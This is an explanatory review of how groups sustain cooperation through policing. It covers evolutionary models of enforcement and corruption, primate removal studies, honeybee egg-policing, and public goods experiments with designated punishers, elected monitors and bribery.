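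Relatedness, r, measures how closely an individual's traits match its group's average for genetic reasons. The individual counts as part of its own group, so r is 1/N in a group of N unrelated members. Without policing, selfishness settles at 1 − r if competing does not directly harm the competitor.

In a group of four unrelated members, r = 0.25 and selfishness settles at 0.75. The group achieves a quarter of its potential, and each member has a fitness of 0.25. A member that raises its selfishness to 0.80 takes a larger share but damages the group enough that its own fitness falls to 0.249. Lowering its selfishness to 0.70 also leaves it with 0.249, because it gives up too much of its share.

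Now suppose one member invests fully in policing (a = 1) at a cost of c = 0.1. The group's average investment is then 0.25, and its success rises from 0.25 to 0.44. The other three members free ride on the enforcer's work, as in the second-order problem, and get 0.44 each, while the enforcer gets 0.39. But the enforcer does better than members of groups without one, who get 0.25, so policing spreads through the population.

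In general, a small investment in policing is worthwhile if r < 1 − c. With r = 0.25, this holds for any cost below 0.75. Policing gives less benefit among close relatives, because their own restraint already keeps the group productive. If r is 0.95, an unpoliced group achieves 95 percent of its potential, and policing at a cost of 0.1 is not worthwhile.

In this basic model, everyone has the same resources. *Policing and group cohesion when resources vary* (Frank, 1996) lets resources differ by replacing the 1 in the first factor with an individual's own resources. When the differences are not too large, an individual with α more resources than average invests α/c more in policing. If c is 0.1, an individual with 7.5 percent more resources than average invests 0.75 more. In Frank's example, half the group has this advantage and invests twice the average, while the other half has 7.5 percent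 less than average and does no policing.

So a small difference in strength can produce a large difference in who polices, although here half the group polices, which is more than a few individuals. The strong spend all their extra resources on policing and end with the same fitness as the weak. Vigour in Frank's model affects only how much an individual can put into policing. Flack and colleagues argue that this is not enough to explain policing in macaques, because the cost of an intervention also depends on who is fighting and whether they recognize the intervener as stronger.

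Policing can also make a group more dangerous if the enforcers disappear. Frank finds that when competing costs nothing, individuals respond to policing by competing harder, because policing makes much of their effort ineffective. With r = 0.25 and c = 0.1, selfishness rises towards 3.3 as policing becomes complete, compared with 0.75 in a group that was never policed. Frank compares this to a deep-sea fish, whose high internal pressure is harmless until someone brings it to the surface. But if competing is costly, strong policing makes individuals compete less.

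El Mouden, West and Gardner (2010), in *The enforcement of cooperation by policing*, question how widely Frank's main result holds, because his model assumes that policing reduces an enforcer's fitness less when selfishness is widespread. In his formula, the loss is proportional to the group's success, so an enforcer in a failing group has little to lose. When they remove this assumption, selection favors policing only at intermediate relatedness. They also find that policing is less favored in large groups and is easier to maintain than to establish.

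The assumption matters in a group of 100 strangers, where r = 0.01. Unpoliced members have a fitness of 0.01, and one full-time enforcer raises the group's success to about 0.02. In Frank's formula, the enforcer loses a tenth of that, or 0.002, and is still better off than without policing. If policing instead took a fixed 0.1, the enforcer would lose ten times what it gained. A lone enforcer in a large population must therefore either lose very little by policing or have an effect much greater than one member's share, and powerful macaques seem to have met both conditions.

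### Enforcers who cheat

Frank's enforcers gain from a better group, but an enforcer might also gain by exploiting the members it polices. Úbeda and Duéñez-Guzmán studied this possibility in *Power and Corruption* (2011). *Evolving Righteousness in a Corrupt World* (Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin, 2012) describes and extends their model. Corruption here means that enforcers themselves cheat in the game, not that they take bribes.

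Members of a large population meet in random pairs. Each is a cooperator, an ordinary cheater, an honest punisher who cooperates, or a corrupt punisher who cheats. Both kinds of punisher penalize any cheater they meet and lose c by doing so. An ordinary cheater loses p when punished, and a corrupt punisher loses q. Strategies that earn more become more common. Members are unrelated and don't remember past partners, and any share of the population may be punishers.

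Corruption is stable if p > q + c, that is, if ordinary cheaters suffer more than corrupt punishers do. Cooperators survive alongside the corrupt punishers only if those punishers hurt one another enough. Otherwise corrupt punishers take over and nobody cooperates.

How much cooperation survives depends on the penalties. In the 2012 simulations, two cooperators earn 2 points each, a cheater earns 4 against a cooperator, who loses 1, and a punisher loses 0.2 points by punishing. The stable mixtures below use these values but leave out the small payments to punishers that the 2012 paper added.

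| Penalty for corrupt punishers (q) | Penalty for cheaters (p) must exceed | Cooperators | Corrupt punishers | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.2 | 37.5% | 62.5% | 0.13 |
| 5 | 5.2 | 68% | 32% | 1.03 |
| 18.8 | 19 | 90% | 10% | 1.70 |

The average payoff would be 2 if everyone cooperated and 0 if everyone cheated. With mild penalties, corruption sustains some cooperation, but the population is hardly better off than if everyone cheated. A corrupt minority of 10 percent can keep the other 90 percent cooperating, but only if the penalties are many times larger than the 2 points earned by cheating a cooperator. Universal cheating also remains stable whatever the penalties, so a few corrupt punishers could not restore cooperation after it had collapsed.

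A later model, in *Hypocrisy and Corruption* (Eldakar, Kammeyer and colleagues, 2018), comes closer to the case of a few powerful enforcers. In it, a powerful selfish minority kept everyone else altruistic when power was very unequal, while group members punished cheaters collectively when power was more equal.

Úbeda and Duéñez-Guzmán concluded that enforcers should always face lighter punishment than everyone else. Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin dispute this, partly because more corrupt societies have more crime and less trust. They add a rule that cooperators give punishers 0.01 points, far less than the 0.2 points a punisher loses by punishing. A population of honest punishers can then be stable if the penalties for ordinary cheaters and corrupt punishers both exceed about 2 points, the extra gain from cheating a cooperator. In simulations that started near full corruption, up to 80 percent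 of runs ended in honest punishment, and equal penalties for the two groups worked best.

However, the honest population has no specialized police, because nearly everyone in it punishes. It is also vulnerable to cooperators who refuse to contribute to punishment. Once cheating has disappeared, they can spread by chance, and if they replace the cooperators who do contribute, punishment no longer sustains honesty.

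### When an institution penalizes the enforcers

An authority may try to stop ordinary members from punishing one another, for instance because it sees them as vigilantes. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) simulates this with 10,000 players on a square grid, each playing against four neighbours. The population starts with equal numbers of plain cooperators, cheaters, punishers who cooperate, and rewarders who cooperate and pay to benefit other cooperators. Players tend to copy neighbours who earn more. An outside institution, which never dies out or runs short of money, can penalize any of these types.

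Penalizing only the cheaters worked best. Penalizing the punishers, or both the punishers and the rewarders, drove cooperation close to zero at nearly every cost and strength of punishment, below its level with no institution. In both cases, the institution removed cooperators and the members who held the cheaters back.

The institution's choice of whom to penalize mattered only when the punishers' own sanctions were strong. When punishing reduced the punisher's payoff by 0.6 and the cheater's by 0.4 or 1, cooperation died out whatever the institution did. When the cheater lost 3, the outcome depended on the institution's policy, but even penalizing only the cheaters preserved less than a third of the initial cooperation. Since three of the four starting types cooperate, fewer than a quarter of the players were still cooperating at the end.

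About 2,500 of the 10,000 players began as punishers, and each could reach only four neighbours. The model therefore covers many weak enforcers under one strong institution, but not the case where an institution penalizes a few powerful enforcers. Its results suggest that a central authority can do harm by treating every act of punishment as an offence. A platform could do the same harm if it suspended any AI agent for sanctioning another while its own enforcement missed most of the cheating.

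### What makes policing cheap

Recognized superiority lets an enforcer succeed without a fight. If others didn't know how strong it was, it would have to prove its strength each time, and retaliation would be likely. Flack and colleagues think macaques probably acquire the policing role by competing for status, as others learn who wins. The company that runs an AI platform can skip this competition and give one agent the power to suspend others. But if the other agents don't know about that power or don't take it into account, the enforcer will have to use it more often than a macaque with recognized status has to use force.

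Conflicts also have to be visible. The macaques lived in an open compound, where an enforcer could see a fight and walk over. Detection is easy in the models too. Punishers in the corruption game always recognize a cheating partner, and those in the 2026 simulations always know which neighbours cheat. Frank's c could include the effort of searching for offenders, but c does not rise as the group grows. Policing secret cheating in a large population would take more effort than any of these models implies.

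An enforcer needs some reason to act, and in Frank's main model that reason is a share in the group's success. Ågren, Davies and Foster (2019), in *Enforcement is central to the evolution of cooperation*, find the same principle from genomes to societies. A shared fate doesn't prevent conflict, but it gives members a reason to protect the group. The enforcer may also have to stay long enough to benefit. In another of Frank's models, cooperators expel selfish members and gain only in a second period, when the group is more cooperative. With relatedness of 0.25 and a cooperation cost of 0.5, policing spreads only when its cost is below half the weight of that second period.

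What the macaques gained from policing is unknown. They may have benefited from a calmer group or, as Flack and colleagues suggest, from a reputation that made others value them as partners. Corrupt punishers have a different incentive. What they take from cooperators makes up for what they lose by punishing, and they need the group to succeed only enough to supply members they can exploit.

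## Whether the pattern holds in other animals

The idea that a few powerful animals keep the peace rests so far on one captive group of pigtailed macaques. Studies of chimpanzees, rhesus macaques, monk parakeets and honeybees differ considerably on whether a few animals usually do the policing, whether those few are impartial, and whether the group suffers when they are removed.

### Chimpanzees

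Rudolf von Rohr, Koski and colleagues (2012), in *Impartial Third-Party Interventions in Captive Chimpanzees*, observed 11 chimpanzees at a zoo in Gossau, Switzerland, for 586 hours. The group was in upheaval because a 15-year-old male named Dig was displacing Ces, the long-standing alpha male, and the zoo had just introduced three adult females. They recorded 438 conflicts and 69 impartial interventions, or about one intervention for every six conflicts.

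Ces made 44 of the 69 interventions and Dig made the other 25. In 31 cases a male only walked up to the fight and stood nearby, and in 26 he ran between the opponents. Sixty of the interventions ended the fight immediately, and the males faced aggression only once. As among the pigtailed macaques, policing took little force and carried little risk.

The group had only two adult males, so it is not surprising that so few animals policed. But rank alone does not explain which ones did. Ces made only 11 of his interventions while he was still alpha, so he didn't need to be alpha to police. Two of the new females were large and ranked just below the two males, yet they never policed. Rudolf von Rohr and colleagues suggest that the others had not fully accepted these females, or that the females did not yet regard the group as their own or were protecting new infants.

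The best predictor of an intervention was the number of animals fighting. Only 26 of the 438 conflicts involved more than two animals, but the odds that a male would step in were about 100 times higher for these. The effect is clear, though its size is very imprecise because there were so few such fights. Whether the conflict turned physical made no detectable difference. In the pigtailed group, removing the males mainly let fights spread and become more violent, so the Gossau males stepped into the fights where policing probably matters most.

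The males may have had selfish reasons for policing. Rudolf von Rohr and colleagues reasoned that males should intervene only in fights between females if they policed to keep females in the group and gain mates, and only in fights between males if they policed to hold down competitors. Of the policed conflicts, 38 were between females, 27 between a male and a female, and 4 between males, which is close to the mix among all conflicts. This rules out the simplest versions of both explanations, but a male could still win favour with females by policing all kinds of fights. Dig also showed some preference for fights between males, although he intervened in only three of them.

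To settle the matter, the researchers turned to records from three other zoos.

| Zoo and period | Upheaval in the group | Conflicts | Policed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gossau | Yes | 438 | 69 |
| Basel | Yes | 66 | 4 |
| Chester, 2000–2003 | Yes | 4,000 | 7 |
| Chester, 2005–2006 | No | 256 | 0 |
| Arnhem, part of 2003 | Yes | 376 | 10 |
| Arnhem, other periods | No | 365 | 3 |

High-ranking females did some of the policing at Chester and Arnhem, which counts against both selfish explanations, since these apply only to males. Rudolf von Rohr and colleagues conclude that policing serves to stabilize the group and becomes more common in times of upheaval. The evidence that upheaval has an effect is thin. At Chester's earlier rate, we would expect less than one policed fight in the calm period's 256 conflicts, so finding none is almost no evidence of a change. If upheaval made no difference at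 Arnhem, a split as uneven as 10 to 3 would still occur about one time in ten.

None of these studies deliberately removed the chimpanzees that policed. The closest case was Arnhem, where the unsettled period followed the death of a female and the removal of one of two brothers who shared the alpha position. Policing became more frequent in the following months. Among the pigtailed macaques, no replacement had emerged within 10 hours, so perhaps the remaining group members need longer to take up the role. But it is unclear whether the removed brother had policed.

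### Rhesus macaques

Jessica Flack and Frans de Waal predicted in 2004 that rhesus macaques would not police in this way. They thought power was too evenly spread in rhesus groups for any animal to stop others' fights easily. They expected these groups to keep order by reinforcing the hierarchy instead. Beisner and McCowan tested the prediction in seven captive groups of 108 to 197 animals at the California National Primate Research Center. In 1,500 hours they recorded 5,485 interventions, of which only 440 were impartial.

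They also counted the side-taking that they regard as policing, which is support for an unrelated animal against a higher-ranking opponent. They left out cases in which the intervener might gain a mate, please a grooming partner or settle an uncertain rank, and cases in which the target outranked the intervener. This left 575 instances of side-taking. A similar filter cut the impartial interventions to 194, so by this count three quarters of policing by rhesus macaques consisted of taking sides.

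Targets rarely responded aggressively to either form of policing. They did so in 3 of the 440 impartial interventions and in 44 of the 510 in which an animal supported an unrelated underdog in a fight with several participants. Supporting an underdog from the animal's own family in a two-party fight was much riskier, with targets fighting back in 253 of 556 cases.

Self-interest still played some part. During the mating season, animals that helped an unrelated underdog of the opposite sex in a two-party fight were more likely to mate with it. Animals that intervened impartially gained no detectable mating advantage.

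At the group level, the results contradicted Flack and de Waal. Groups with more successful impartial interventions in multi-party fights had fewer serious injuries, and groups with more successful support for unrelated animals in such fights had less severe aggression. Successful support for higher-ranking relatives, which reinforces the hierarchy, was associated with more injuries.

In *Social power, conflict policing, and the role of subordination signals*, Beisner, Hannibal and colleagues measured power in the same seven groups from silent bared-teeth displays, much as Flack had done, but they also counted indirect chains of signals. If C signals to B and B signals to A, some of C's submission counts towards A's power. By this measure, power was also unevenly spread, with most adults having little or none and a few having a great deal. More powerful animals made more impartial interventions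 in six of the seven groups. In the seventh, rank predicted these interventions better than power did.

Policing was less concentrated than power. In three groups, the alpha male policed the most, doing up to a third of the total. In the other four, two to five animals did 35 to 45 percent of the policing, so more than half came from the rest of the group. By comparison, four pigtailed macaques made 73 percent of the successful impartial interventions in their group. The measures are not identical, but rhesus groups seem to depend less on a few animals for policing.

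*Network Stability Is a Balancing Act of Personality, Power, and Conflict Dynamics* (McCowan, Beisner and colleagues, 2011) found that males unrelated to the two top families intervened more successfully than other males. According to Beisner and colleagues, alpha males born in the group tend not to police aggression by their high-ranking female relatives. Group 10 had such an alpha and the worst injury rate of the seven groups. It had also gone through two recent overthrows of leading families, and its most active enforcers were neither the highest-ranking nor the most powerful animals. An enforcer's lack of relatives among the powerful may matter more than strict impartiality in each fight.

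### Policing or family ties

Kinship is a rival explanation for why some rhesus groups are calmer. Female rhesus macaques live among their maternal relatives, groom them and support them in fights. As a group ages, the mothers who connect each family's branches die, and average relatedness within the family falls. *Detecting Instability in Animal Social Networks* examined 48 families and found that those with lower relatedness broke into more grooming cliques and fought more among themselves. In its statistical model, fights between relatives rose from 1 percent of a family's fights at the highest relatedness to 12 percent at the lowest.

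These families came from the same seven groups as the policing results. The table combines the counts from both studies and lists the groups in order of injuries serious enough for hospital treatment.

| Group | Impartial interventions per 100 animals | Average relatedness within families | Serious injuries per 100 animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 83 | 0.17 | 9 |
| 8 | 47 | 0.20 | 17 |
| 1 | 42 | 0.29 | 21 |
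| 18 | 34 | 0.18 | 21 |
| 16 | 17 | 0.11 | 36 |
| 5 | 40 | 0.16 | 40 |
| 10 | 34 | 0.13 | 67 |

Policing and family relatedness could each explain why some groups had fewer injuries. The calmest group had by far the most impartial interventions, but relatedness fits the injury pattern better, since all four groups with few injuries had closer families than the three with many. Seven groups are too few to separate the two influences, and each may affect the other. For example, close families might have fewer dangerous fights for enforcers to stop. The comparison also can't show whether policing prevents violence or violence discourages policing.

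Beisner, McCowan and colleagues (2026), in *A cross-center comparison of the relationship between matriline fragmentation, grooming cohesion*, retested the family explanation with 105 families from 16 groups, including the original seven and nine at a centre in Georgia. Families with lower relatedness again groomed less cohesively, and cohesion fell most clearly once average relatedness dropped below about 0.16. These families also used more severe aggression against their own members. However, the earlier finding that they were more violent towards the whole group depended largely on young males who had stayed in their birth groups. When the researchers counted only aggression by females, the link in the California groups was weak and not statistically significant. The link did appear in the Georgia groups, which had few of these young males.

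### Removing powerful rhesus macaques

Researchers have also temporarily removed enforcers, the animals that usually intervene impartially, from rhesus groups. Beisner, Wooddell and Hannibal (2019), in *High rates of aggression do not predict rates of trauma*, studied six groups that went through various disturbances, including such removals. In undisturbed periods, more impartial intervention again went with fewer injuries. After the removals, injury rates were lower where total aggression was higher, the opposite of what one would expect. Perhaps frequent minor aggression helps keep order when the usual enforcers are gone. These are associations between rates, so they do not establish that injuries rose because the enforcers had left.

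The effect of removing animals depends heavily on which ones are removed. *Social stability via management of natal males in captive rhesus macaques* (2024) reports that aggression against the established hierarchy rose after researchers removed selected high-ranking males from the five groups in which they had been born. This looks like the kind of struggle for rank that the pigtailed macaque study had ruled out.

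Losing a leading female can be much worse. At the California centre, group 16 collapsed into severe violence four days after staff removed its alpha female to treat an eye infection, and another group collapsed ten days after losing its alpha female. *Detecting Instability* attributes these collapses to the break-up of top families that were already fragmented. Group 16 had the lowest relatedness of the seven groups, but it also had the least impartial policing, and alpha females sometimes police. The collapses support Flack's decision to leave the alpha female in place, but they can't show which of an alpha female's roles had kept the groups stable.

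When a group loses a female ranked below the alpha, the damage can stay within her family. *Matrilineal Behavioral and Physiological Changes following the Removal of a Non-Alpha Matriarch* found no significant rise in aggression in the two other families observed.

Power makes it easy to police others but also to bully them, so the powerful are sometimes the problem. Judge, de Waal and Paul (1994), in *Removal of a trauma-inflicting alpha matriline from a group of rhesus macaques*, describe a large captive group in which the top-ranking family caused an outbreak of serious wounding. They concluded that removing the animals responsible can be an effective remedy.

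### Monk parakeets

In *Perturbations of key individuals trigger shifts in group-level dominance patterns*, van der Marel, Francis and colleagues removed the top-ranked parakeet from a captive group of 20 for eight days and then put it back. They did this with three birds in turn. Each time, they checked whether the other birds attacked any bird ranked below them, focused on those just below them, or focused on those far below them, which the researchers call bullying.

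The group's pattern of attacks stayed the same after two of the three removals of a top-ranked bird. After all three returns, it changed from attacks on any lower-ranked bird to bullying. The researchers concluded that the group withstood the loss of a top-ranked bird but was sensitive to its return.

The larger published study, *Social manipulations trigger shifts in group-level dominance patterns*, supports only the second half of that conclusion. It covers nine removals and returns of top-ranked birds in three groups. The pattern changed after six of the nine removals and six of the nine returns, so the groups were not especially resistant to losing top-ranked birds. But after eight of the nine returns, the group showed the bullying pattern, having either switched to it or kept it.

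Even the changes after removals may have had little to do with them. In the two groups studied in 2022, the pattern changed after 12 of 24 removals and returns and, by the study's counts, in 13 of the 26 intervals in which nobody removed or returned a bird. Either the pattern often changed without any disturbance, or each disturbance had effects that lasted beyond the first few days. The experiment gives better evidence about the form aggression took than about how often the pattern changed.

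Over three days, the group directed an average of 533 aggressive acts at each returning bird, compared with 218 at birds of similar rank just before the return. The returning birds did not regain their old positions. An enforcer whose authority depends on recognized rank might likewise be unable to police after a long absence.

Nobody measured policing in these parakeets, and the researchers chose birds only by rank. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a dominant animal leaves and returns, but it provides no evidence about enforcers as such.

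### Honeybees

Honeybees police cheating over reproduction without relying on a few powerful individuals. Workers do not mate, but they can lay unfertilized eggs, which develop into males. In 1989 Francis Ratnieks and Kirk Visscher placed male eggs laid by workers and by queens in colonies that had a queen. The workers there destroyed the worker-laid eggs much faster than the queen-laid ones.

Ratnieks had explained a year earlier why workers might do this. A worker's relatedness to a son of the queen is 0.25. If the queen has mated with n males and each has fathered an equal share of the workers, then

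relatedness to another worker's son = 0.125 + 0.25/n

A worker's relatedness to her brothers is 0.25. If the queen has mated with one male, the worker's average relatedness to other workers' sons is 0.375, so she does better genetically if the colony raises her nephews. With two mates it is 0.25, and she should be indifferent. With ten it is 0.15, and she does better if the colony raises the queen's sons. Honeybee queens usually mate with ten or more males. However, a worker's relatedness to her own son is always 0.5, so each worker has a genetic reason to lay her own eggs and destroy those of other workers.

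Egg-eating differs from policing in macaques because any worker bee can do it and the eggs cannot fight back, so an enforcer needs no special strength. It is also not impartial, because workers target eggs laid by other workers. The bees must be able to tell these eggs from the queen's, just as an enforcer in a public goods game has to know who contributed.

Policing by many individuals also appears to deter workers from reproducing. In 2006 Tom Wenseleers and Ratnieks compared ten species of wasps and bees and found that fewer workers tried to reproduce in species where nestmates destroyed worker-laid eggs more effectively. This is a correlation across species, and a removal experiment like Flack's would make little sense here, because a colony contains thousands of potential enforcers and removing three would have little effect. Honeybee policing does break down after a colony permanently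 loses its queen, and many workers then lay eggs. But losing the queen also ends the supply of her eggs, which made policing worthwhile.

### Which parts of the macaque finding carry over

| Species | Do a few animals do most of the policing? | Are they impartial? | Has anyone removed them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigtailed macaques | Yes | Yes, by definition | Yes, in one group |
| Chimpanzees | Yes, in small numbers of cases | Yes, by definition | Not deliberately |
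| Rhesus macaques | Partly | About a quarter of the time | Yes, without a clear answer |
| Monk parakeets | Unknown | Unknown | Only top-ranked birds, whether or not they policed |
| Honeybees | No | No | No |

The best-supported generalization is that high-ranking primates can stop other animals' fights at little risk to themselves. Observers found this in pigtailed macaques, chimpanzees and rhesus macaques by watching what happened when an animal stepped in, so the finding does not depend on experiments that remove the animals that intervene.

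Impartiality is a weaker candidate for an essential feature of policing. The studies of pigtailed macaques and chimpanzees counted only impartial interventions as policing, so they could not have found any other kind. When Beisner and McCowan looked for policing by side-taking, they found more of it than of impartial policing. Policing also doesn't require a small number of enforcers. Having only a few suits breaking up fights, where an enforcer has to intimidate the opponents, but honeybees can police without this limit because destroying an egg requires no power over the bee that laid it.

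The claim that losing its police makes a group worse still depends mainly on the pigtailed macaque experiment. The rhesus correlations also support it, but they fit the family explanation about as well, and most of the other removals took away rank, kinship or a source of violence along with any policing. The pigtailed group did not allow a comparison between removing enforcers and removing equally powerful animals that do not police. Rhesus macaques may be the best species for that comparison, since power and policing do not always go together in their groups.

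## Human groups with one designated punisher

The macaque removals could not separate the effect of policing from the effect of power. Experiments with people can avoid this problem by giving one randomly chosen person the sole power to punish, then comparing the group with others that have no punishers or many. The experiments below all use public goods games, so they test centralized sanctioning of free riders, not the breaking up of fights.

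### One punisher or many

O'Gorman, Henrich and Van Vugt (2009), in *Constraining free riding in public goods games*, compared groups in which nobody could punish, every member could punish every other, or only one member could punish. A single punisher raised contributions about as much as punishment by everyone did, and groups with a single punisher earned more, after subtracting the cost of punishing, than groups in which everyone could punish.

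The difference in earnings makes sense because several people may punish the same free rider. In the earlier example of five players, a contributor can spend 2 points to take 6 from a lone free rider. One sanction is enough to make free riding unprofitable, since free riding gains only 5 points. That sanction destroys 8 points in all, but if all four contributors punish, they destroy 32 of the group's 110 points.

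A designated punisher also can't wait for another member to punish, which removes part of the second-order free-rider problem. A selfish punisher could still keep the money and not punish, but people often punish anyway. In *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors*, the strongest members punished even when it cost them more than they gained. In the experiment by Gross and colleagues, handing over the power to punish sustained cooperation, while ordinary peer punishment failed to overcome free riding.

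*Strike one hundred to educate one*, however, cites a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many experiments, in which punishment by peers was more effective than by a central authority. The paper adds that the authority's legitimacy matters, and that sanctions by an elected authority work better than those by peers.

### Elected and random monitors in Uganda

*Centralized sanctioning and legitimate authority promote cooperation in humans* (Baldassarri and Grossman, 2011) tested whether the way a punisher is chosen affects cooperation. The researchers recruited 1,543 farmers from 50 producer cooperatives in Uganda. Some groups played without punishment. In others, a randomly chosen farmer became the monitor, the only player who could fine the rest. In a third set of groups, the players voted by secret ballot to elect a monitor with the same powers.

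F1000's *Legitimate authority?* (2011), a commentary on the study, reports that a randomly chosen monitor raised contributions and kept them higher, and that an elected monitor raised them further. The power to fine can therefore raise contributions even when the person who holds it is chosen at random.

In *Essays on Leadership Selection and Public Goods Provision in Self-Help Organizations*, Grossman (2011) attributes the extra effect of elections to legitimacy, meaning that people feel morally obliged to follow an authority and accept its right to govern. Elected monitors might instead punish more strictly because they want to be re-elected, but the experiment ruled this out by having each group choose its monitor only once. Voters might also pick people who are better at getting others to contribute. To limit this, Grossman drew the players at random from six villages and left out anyone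 with a leadership role in the cooperative.

The elected monitors were disproportionately male, locally born, educated and rich. Grossman controls for such differences but can do so only for measured traits, so part of the benefit of elections may come from deference to high-status people. A cleaner test would hold an election in every group and then randomly choose whether the winner or a similar person takes office.

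The farmers face much the same dilemma at work. A cooperative gets better prices by selling everyone's crops in bulk. Local middlemen then raise what they pay farmers to compete, and they collect the crops at the farm and pay cash on delivery. Each farmer does best to sell to a middleman while the others sell through the cooperative, but if too many do this, bulk selling collapses. Farmers who regarded their cooperative's managers as legitimate sold more through the cooperative, as did those who contributed more in the game. Higher sales could also increase perceived legitimacy, since members may think better of their managers when the cooperative is doing well.

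*Political Accountability and Democratic Institutions* (Castillo and Hamman, 2020), a later laboratory experiment, compared elected punishers with appointed ones and found only "muted effects" on group outcomes. Punishers who faced repeated elections did contribute as much as other members, unlike those who were elected only once or appointed. The evidence that a single punisher can raise contributions is therefore stronger than the evidence that electing the punisher raises them further.

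### The bribery game

The farmers' monitors could not take bribes in exchange for leniency. Muthukrishna (2018), in *Corruption, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Prosocial Institutions*, describes bribery as small-scale cooperation that undermines cooperation on a larger scale, because the briber and the official help each other but harm everyone else. Muthukrishna, Francois and colleagues (2017), in *Corrupting cooperation and how anti-corruption strategies may backfire*, recreated this situation in a game with 274 people in Canada, who played in groups of four to seven. Baltaji and Varshney later adapted the game for AI agents.

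A round went as follows:

1. Each player received 12 points and paid 2 in tax, which left 10. The computer chose one player at random as leader for that round.
2. Each player divided the 10 points between a private account, the common pool and a payment to the leader. The leader could contribute to the pool too. The instructions used neutral language and did not call the payment a bribe.
3. The leader saw the other players' choices without their names. For each player, the leader could take points away, accept the payment or do nothing, but could not do two of these at once. Refused payments went back to the player.

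Leaders paid for fines with the tax points, not from their own earnings, and any unused tax was lost. A comparison game was identical except that players could not pay the leader.

The researchers assigned each group a marginal per-capita return, ρ, of either 0.3 or 0.6 and one of two levels of leader power. A weak leader removed 1 point from a player for every tax point spent, and a strong leader removed 3. Each group then played four of five versions of the game in random order, for at least ten rounds each.

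A selfish leader should prefer bribes to contributions. In a group of five, the leader gets 4 points if each other member pays a bribe of 1 point. If they put the same points into the pool, the leader gets 1.2 points at a return of 0.3 and 2.4 at a return of 0.6. Muthukrishna and colleagues therefore predicted that leaders would threaten fines to obtain bribes, and that stronger leaders would obtain more.

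At the low return, the briber can also gain from the exchange. A player who contributes all 10 points gets 3 back, a net loss of 7, and the leader also gets 3. If the player instead keeps 6 points and pays the leader 4, the player loses only 4 and the leader gets 4. Both are better off than under full contribution, while the other three members each get 3 points less. At a return of 0.6, no bribe can make both better off than full contribution, because the player loses only 4 points by contributing and the leader gets 6.

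A leader might still take bribes at the high return. Contributions are fixed before the leader decides, so refusing a bribe gains the leader nothing in that round. The computer also picks a new leader every round, so a selfish leader has little reason to build a reputation for honesty.

### What bribery did to contributions

When players could pay the leader, average contributions fell by 1.4 points a round, or 25 percent, which implies a drop from about 5.6 to 4.2 of the 10 points. Strong leaders' odds of accepting a bribe were about twice those of weak leaders, and strong leaders were much less likely to do nothing. Players also offered strong leaders larger bribes.

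In the simple theory of deterrence, a larger fine makes free riding less attractive. If the enforcer takes bribes, a larger fine also raises the bribe needed to avoid it. Stronger leaders slightly raised contributions when bribery was impossible and lowered them when it was possible. But leaders were less selfish than the prediction assumed. Even in the bribery game, they fined people for contributing little, and strong leaders did so more than weak ones.

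The researchers also tried three remedies. Under partial transparency, everyone saw how much the leader had contributed. Under full transparency, they also saw each player's contribution and payment, without names, and what the leader did in response. Under leader investment, all 10 of the leader's points went into the pool automatically, so that the leader had a large stake in its success.

The table gives changes in contributions in standard deviations, a measure of how widely contributions varied. One standard deviation was about 3.3 points.

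| Return and leader | Effect of allowing bribery | Then adding partial transparency | Then adding full transparency | Then adding leader investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low return, weak leader | −0.21 | −0.10 | −0.01 | −0.25 |
| Low return, strong leader | −0.53 | −0.01 | +0.47 | +0.36 |
| High return, weak leader | −0.39 | +0.09 | +0.24 | +0.24 |
| High return, strong leader | −0.57 | +0.13 | +0.32 | +0.36 |

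Bribery reduced contributions in all four settings, and more so when the leader was strong. It reduced them at least as much at the high return as at the low one, even though no bribe at the high return could have left both the briber and the leader better off than a full contribution. This fits the explanation that leaders took whatever bribes they were offered once contributions were fixed.

Full transparency worked well when the leader was strong or the return was high. With a strong leader and a low return, it brought contributions to a level not statistically significantly different from the level without bribery. With a weak leader and a low return, it had no effect. Muthukrishna and colleagues think that players there learned from disclosure only that few others were contributing. Muthukrishna adds that players also learn from it how large a bribe to pay and get no reason not to pay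 one.

There is less evidence that transparency can backfire than the paper's title may suggest. Transparency lowered contributions significantly only when it was partial, and only in the setting with a weak leader and a low return. The drop was about a third of a point, and that setting had 71 participants. Leader investment lowered contributions more there, by about 0.8 points. The researchers suggest that weak leaders took bribes to try to recover the contributions they were forced to make.

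The benefits of leader investment in the other settings are also uncertain. Muthukrishna and colleagues warn that in such small groups, one player's forced contribution has a large effect on the pool. The largest gain from leader investment in the table is 0.36 standard deviations, or about 1.2 points. If the averages include the leader's own points, the leader's forced contribution could account for most of that gain, since raising one of five players from about 4 points to 10 would add more than a point to the average.

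Leaders seemed somewhat more likely to accept bribes if they had lived in more corrupt countries, and less likely if their families came from such countries. These two measures overlap considerably, and the effect of having lived in a corrupt country appeared only when the analysis also accounted for family origin, so that effect may not be reliable.

After the experiment, the researchers asked 194 of the participants which version of the game they would prefer. Most wanted a leader who could punish, and most also wanted the game to include both bribery and transparency. They may have been thinking of what they could earn when it was their turn to lead.

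Even without bribes, how leaders are paid may affect whether their punishment promotes cooperation. In many small-scale societies, someone who detects a cheat may keep part of the fine. *Punishment: one tool, many uses*, a review, describes an experiment in Liberia in which leaders' punishment promoted cooperation only when they received a flat fee, not when they profited from punishing.

### Did the groups earn more?

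A rise in contributions doesn't guarantee a rise in earnings, because enforcement and fines both use up points. Of the three main experiments, the one by O'Gorman and colleagues gives the clearest evidence on earnings. Its groups earned more with a single punisher than with peer punishment, after the points lost to punishment were deducted. The main result from Uganda and the results of the bribery game concern contributions. Every version of the bribery game also had a leader, so it can't show whether groups would have earned more without one.

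The rules determine how much a leader must raise contributions to be worth the tax. The five players together pay 10 points in tax each round. At a return of 0.3, each contributed point adds only half a point to the group's total, so contributions would have to rise by 20 points, or 4 per player, to cover the tax. At a return of 0.6, each contributed point adds 2 points, so a rise of 1 point per player would be enough. Any fines would raise these thresholds. A leader who raises contributions by the same amount in two groups can therefore leave the group with the higher return better off and the other worse off.

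Bribes only move points from one player to another, so the group's loss comes from lower contributions. If each of five players contributes 1.4 points less, the pool receives 7 points less, and the group loses 3.5 points a round at the low return and 14 at the high return. Bribery therefore does more harm where cooperation is more productive, although a richer group may notice the loss less.

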